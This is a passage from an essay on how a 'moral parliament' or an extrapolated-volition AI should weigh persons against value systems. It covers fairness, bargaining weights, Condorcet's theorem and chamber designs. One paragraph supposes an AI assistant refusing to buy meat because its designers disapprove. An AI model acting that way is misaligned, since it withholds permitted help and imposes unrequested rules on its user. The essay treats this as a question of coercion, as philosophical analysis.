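If delegates pursue extrapolated volitions, people have less reason to lie. False survey answers and loaded questions would not affect an AI that modelled people's minds directly. It would recognise that the quarrel about the office door was staged, and it could undo the effects of propaganda based on false claims.

Baum accepts that an AI using extrapolated volition might avoid attempts to manipulate people's values, but says it might face other forms of manipulation. Extrapolation starts with the people who exist, so it cannot represent the values of someone killed before the count. A thousand sincere copies would also still be a thousand sincere supporters after extrapolation.

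Real changes in people's values are a harder case. Someone who has valued a tradition since childhood may have no false belief for the AI to correct, even if a government imposed that tradition on their grandparents by force. Learning the history might not change their mind. A movement that wanted two blocs could teach half its children to care sincerely about a side issue. Because CEV gives more weight to strongly held wishes, a movement could also gain by making its existing members more fervent.

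Uncertainty would discourage some of these plans, since few people can predict what their converts or children would want after years of ideal reflection. It would discourage a manufacturer of digital minds less if the manufacturer could design values that survived reflection.

An AI might notice that somebody had created a large part of the population to influence the result, but it would still need a reason to disregard those minds. It could ask what the population would want it to do about them. But if C's ten supporters had already added two hundred copies to the original hundred people, their side would have 210 of the 300 votes on whether copies should count.

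## Whether persons or value systems have the claim to be represented

Whether people with the same values should count separately depends on whether delegates represent people or value systems. A hundred such people have a hundred claims if each person has a claim to influence the decisions that will govern their lives, but they share one if the claim to be heard belongs to their value system.

The two sides disagree about whether a value system's weight should depend on how many people hold it or be equal for all value systems, and about who decides what a delegate wants. The number of delegates does not divide them, because a bloc weighted by size, with a geometric mandate, has the same effect as separate delegates for its members.

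### People can be wronged

A value system cannot suffer, and it cannot live under a rule it rejects. If everyone who believed in it freely changed their minds, an AI that ignored it would wrong nobody. For this reason, philosophers who write about AI alignment, the task of giving AI systems the right goals or values, often state the problem in terms of people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks how to choose an AI's principles without some people imposing their values on others. Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims in *A Matter of Principle?*.

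Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider whether the wrong would be coercion. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who wrote the red-team analysis.) If a person's AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove of meat, the designers may be coercing that person through the machine, but only if the person can't easily use another assistant or go to the shop. A moral parliament settles one outcome for everybody, so nobody can go elsewhere, which makes the worry more serious than it is for one product among many.

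Since nobody can prove which values are correct, designers cannot justify the coercion by showing that they are right. Giving everyone affected a say might justify it instead. Steingrüber and Baum consider this argument unfinished, because any voting procedure rests on moral assumptions that some people could reasonably reject. But the argument does explain what is wrong with giving every bloc equal weight in the budget example, where each supporter of C has six times the weight of each supporter of A. Each supporter of A has less weight because more people share their view, which is a poor justification to give someone who has to live with the result.

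People without delegates can also be wronged. Arbital's entry on CEV imagines that 90 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, would want a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. Giving each living human a delegate would treat those humans equally, but the artificial people would have only the other 10 per cent to protect them. Giving each value system equal weight might protect them better, but only if enough of the systems represented condemned slavery.

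### A rule that rivals could accept in advance

In the same entry, Yudkowsky defends giving every living person equal weight because rivals could agree to it before they know the result. Similarly, two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron would each object if the other programmed a figure into an AI, and both would dislike a compromise figure, but they might agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence.

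Yudkowsky argues that Alice can't easily persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should follow her extrapolated volition instead of Bob's, unless they expect hers to be closer to their own, so they may as well extrapolate everybody's. He calls this the obvious Schelling point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. He would leave out the dead at first, because they can't withdraw their support and the living can decide to include them later. He would count young children and members of uncontacted tribes from the start, partly because they will live in the future the AI shapes and partly because exceptions would make the rule less simple.

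The reader who objects beneath Arbital's entry that some people would count past or future generations also offers a version in which Carol is rich and wants weight to depend on people's current influence in the world. The reader suggests that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural rule would give each person enough influence to have no reason to break the agreement. The reader also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow, trying to be fair, and facing justified complaints whether they shared out all resources equally or left everything as it is.

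The objection is strong because equal weights do not make people equally powerful. Suppose one person in a hundred owns the computers and could secure 20 per cent of the budget for a project that nobody else wants, while the others could secure nothing alone. If the designer uses these amounts as fallbacks, the Nash solution gives the owner's project 20.8 per cent, even with equal weights. If the designer sets everyone's fallback at zero, the project gets 1 per cent, and the owner, who could get 20 per cent alone, would do better to stay out of the parliament.

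But the reader's alternatives do little to support representing value systems. Weighting people by influence or counting the dead changes how much weight each person has, but the weight still goes to persons. A parliament of value systems would need a list of value systems that rivals could accept in advance, and it is much easier to agree on who is alive than on how many value systems there are.

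### One hearing for every serious view

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, make the fullest case for representing ideas. They propose a Chamber of Discourses, where a discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, including assumptions about who can act and what motivates them, and judgements about what is good. In one discourse about crime, offending is a rational choice and the remedy is deterrence, while in another, social conditions are to blame and the remedy is social policy. Unlike a value system, a discourse therefore mixes values with beliefs about the facts.

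Dryzek and Niemeyer first argue that decisions are better when every relevant discourse is represented, however few people hold it. A policy improves when people criticise it from every relevant angle, and a criticism is no better for having many supporters. Allocating seats in proportion to numbers can even do harm, because a group that leans one way tends to move further that way as it talks. They see some use even in representing a view that nobody holds, as the Catholic Church used to do when it appointed a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint.

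Their moral argument is that most people draw on several discourses, and that representing each person as a single whole can suppress some of them. A government employee might prefer one party on moral grounds but vote for another for fear of losing a job. A chamber of discourses would represent both the moral view and the concern about the job. They don't claim that discourses have rights of their own.

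This answers the complaint that pooling lets someone else decide which of a person's values matter, since an ordinary election can also hide some of them. But that problem comes mainly from ballots, which record only one choice. A mandate ranks outcomes, so the employee's own delegate could know how much job security the employee would give up for a better government. If two discourses with equal votes represented the two concerns instead, whoever designed the chamber would have set that trade-off.

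Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest finding the discourses by asking several hundred people to rank between 35 and 60 statements about an issue. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then identifies common patterns in the rankings, and the people who fit a pattern most closely can represent it. A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses. One was a continuing commitment to democracy despite recent disasters, and its best fit was a public relations manager. Another was support for economic development under a disciplined autocracy, and its two best fits were a student and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics.

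Dryzek and Niemeyer recognise that this method could empower an unaccountable elite of social scientists. To guard against this, they would take the statements from ordinary political language, ask representatives whether a plain summary of the discourse describes them, and invite the public to comment on the list.

The list of discourses would matter a great deal if each had an equal vote. One historical survey that Dryzek and Niemeyer cite lists seven environmentalist discourses in American politics and one that opposes them. With one vote each, the environmentalist side would have 87.5 per cent of the votes whatever the public thought. However, Dryzek and Niemeyer leave the voting rule open and see no justification for letting discourses veto decisions that affect them. Unlike delegates with a fixed mandate, their representatives may change their minds if they can justify the change in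 terms that make sense within their discourse. Their argument supports giving every serious view a hearing, but not equal bargaining weight.

### Finding the right answer or dividing control

Hearing arguments helps a parliament find the right answer, and weights divide control among people who still disagree. Schuster and Kilov (2025) use a similar distinction in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* to criticise three common alignment methods, including RLHF. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, these methods provide neither enough reason to believe an AI's answers are right nor political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that the methods are ways of putting values into an AI, and that either experts or the public could choose those values. A designer choosing a roster of delegates cannot use this reply, because the roster is part of how the values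 are chosen.

When the aim is to find the right answer, the number of people who hold a view is good evidence only if they reached it separately. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If 101 such voters are each right 55 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time.

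Suppose instead that a hundred people take their opinions from three teachers, who have sixty, thirty and ten followers and are each right 55 per cent of the time. The first teacher's followers always form the majority, so the majority is also right 55 per cent of the time. Giving each teacher's bloc one vote would do slightly better, at about 57 per cent. A designer can't tell from similarity alone which case applies, so pooling people who agree may remove double counting or throw away evidence.

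Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, although weaker versions exist. They add that a panel of experts could use the same theorem, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is one of the things in doubt.

If the parliament's only purpose were to find the right answer, its designer would weight each value system by their credence in it, as in the parliament for one person, rather than by head count or equally. If the designer considered C's value system 60 per cent likely to be right, C would get 60 per cent of the budget despite having only ten supporters. Weights would be equal only if the designer considered every system on the list equally likely to be right.

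Extra copies also don't help catch mistakes. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, worry that an argument about the evolutionary origins of morality could persuade an AI to abandon sound values. They propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks that acts only with a high level of agreement. In their illustration, three instances of the language model GPT-4 reason as a utilitarian, a believer in duty-based ethics and a defender of common-sense morality. They vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against prevents the killing. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument, all three would accept it one time in a thousand, whereas three identical members would accept it one time in ten.

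Requiring such agreement makes sense only when waiting is safer than acting, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that waiting is not safer in combat or on a motorway. It would also be a strange way to share a budget, since one member could block every proposed split.

If the aim is to divide control fairly, the number of supporters matters because each person has a claim. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If everybody's claim is equally strong, the budget is split 60, 30 and 10. If the decision affected C's ten supporters so heavily that each of their claims was three times as strong as other people's, the shares would be 50, 25 and 25. C's larger share would be due to what was at stake for its supporters rather than the rarity of their values.

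A parliament for an AI might need to serve both aims, but it can do so at different stages. Under CEV, extrapolation is supposed to correct people's mistakes before their delegates meet. The remaining disagreements are between well-informed parties who have no agreed test of who is right and must all live with the result. The main task is then to divide control fairly, so weight should go to persons rather than value systems. People's present opinions contain more mistakes, so a parliament based on them has more reason to seek out views with few supporters. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave, not as the final standard, and warns that a single moderate answer can hide several clusters of incompatible values.

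People may also accept a procedure that ignores how many supporters each value has. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes one in which participants judge whether following one value instead of another in a particular situation would make a person wiser. An algorithm then uses these judgements to identify the group's wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. But the case concerned what ChatGPT should say to one girl, and people might be less willing to accept a result that governed their own lives.

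### Can billions of delegates negotiate?

Eight billion delegates could form about 32 billion billion pairs, so they could not all talk to one another. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that large citizens' assemblies divide into groups of no more than about twenty, and that most issues have few enough discourses for one such group to represent them all.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) notes that earlier systems for AI-assisted deliberation need a human to supply each contribution when it is needed. AI delegates remove that limit, but they don't make eight billion separate negotiations practical. Dale and Saad think running several AIs for one decision has a modest cost, because training a model costs far more than running it, but their example has only three members.

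If several delegates are identical, one can represent them all with their combined weight. Most people differ, but a designer could put them in groups of twenty, let each group bargain internally, then combine the groups into larger groups of twenty, and so on. Eight levels would be enough for everyone alive. Nested bargaining would leave each person's influence unchanged as long as the weights and fallbacks were consistent.

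With one delegate per person, nobody has to draw lines between blocs. The designer still has to decide who counts as a person and what each one wants, but so does the designer of a parliament with size-weighted blocs. Separate delegates are also easier to correct. *Habermolt* describes a legitimacy gap that arises when representatives make decisions instead of the people they represent. Someone who disagrees with a delegate of their own can ask for a change to its mandate without also having to persuade the 80 million others who might share a bloc's delegate.

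### Deep democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) follow a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". The process would reflect both how many people care about something and how much they care, and even very unusual values would have a place in the future. John recommends it to people who cannot align an AI to their own values, who think it wrong to try, or who fear a race in which everyone tries.

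But the proposal does not determine an outcome without a rule for combining people's values. John mentions bargaining theory and quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last. He also says that democracy in this ideal sense is basically equivalent to enlightened preference utilitarianism. C's supporters would get 10 per cent of the budget under the Nash bargaining solution but nothing if the AI maximised total utility, although both methods take their values fully into account.

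John also argues that if a few things are astronomically more valuable than everything else, giving everyone a say makes it likely that some of the future will go to those things. This is an argument about finding the right answer, and it doesn't clearly favour representing persons over value systems. If only C's supporters are right, weighting by persons devotes 10 per cent of the budget to what matters most, while equal blocs devote 33 per cent. If only A's supporters are right, the figures are 60 and 33 per cent.

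### Intermediate designs

Size-weighted blocs with internal bargaining keep each person's influence and shorten the debate. A designer could add a version of Dryzek and Niemeyer's check by showing people a plain summary of their bloc's mandate. Anyone who did not recognise their own values in it could leave with their unit of weight and have a separate delegate.

This gives small blocs no special protection, so the designer might also guarantee them a minimum. The table compares two such guarantees with the head-count and equal-weight rules. The last column shows what happens if C's supporters present themselves as two blocs of five.

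| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Share of C as two blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head count only | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| At least 20% for each bloc | 53% | 27% | 20% | 40% |
| A fifth of the budget split equally between blocs, the rest by head count | 55% | 31% | 15% | 18% |
| Equal weight for each bloc | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

A fixed minimum for each bloc rewards splitting even more than equal weights do, because it doubles C's share. Setting aside a fifth of the budget would cap the share of C's supporters at 28 per cent, however many blocs they formed.

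Kaczmarek and colleagues offer another model of a guaranteed share in their work on one person's moral uncertainty. In their model, if the theories can't agree, each spends its own share of the person's resources. In one example, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If each theory spent half her savings, one on fertility treatment and the other on contraception, the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, so they agree to spend all her savings on nets.

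A population could use the same fallback by giving each person an equal share of the resources. That would protect minorities without preventing a deal that everyone prefers. The designer would have to forbid people from spending their shares on harming others, or malicious minorities could still make threats.

A parliament could also have two chambers, one weighted by persons and one with an equal vote for each value system, and require a majority in both. A's sixty supporters could not pass a proposal alone, because they would have only one of the three votes in the second chamber. B and C could not pass one together, because they have only forty supporters between them. A would need one partner, which could be C, so B's thirty supporters might still get nothing. If no coalition forms, the fallback applies.

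Arbital's entry describes a second chamber as a safeguard against outcomes such as the legal slavery of artificial people. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition. It then extrapolates the volitions of those who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and lets them approve or reject the result but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated volition that would disregard everyone else if it had the power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down. The check might prevent a catastrophe, but it gives a veto to the people who built the AI, even though giving everyone alive equal weight was supposed to keep them from having special power.

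Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that a Chamber of Discourses could be advisory or serve as an upper house. Another of their designs separates people who identify strongly with one discourse from those who draw on several. The first group would open up the issues and the second would judge between them. Dale and Saad consider having one body debate and the members of another decide independently, to reduce the risk of groupthink.

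Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, and divide the work of setting an AI's values into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them. A parliament could divide its work similarly. A chamber representing value systems, including some with hardly any supporters, would find reasons and propose compromises. Delegates weighted by the number of people they represent would then bargain over the proposals. The designer would still have to choose which value systems to include. A mistake in that choice could keep a good idea off the agenda, but it would not change anybody's bargaining weight.
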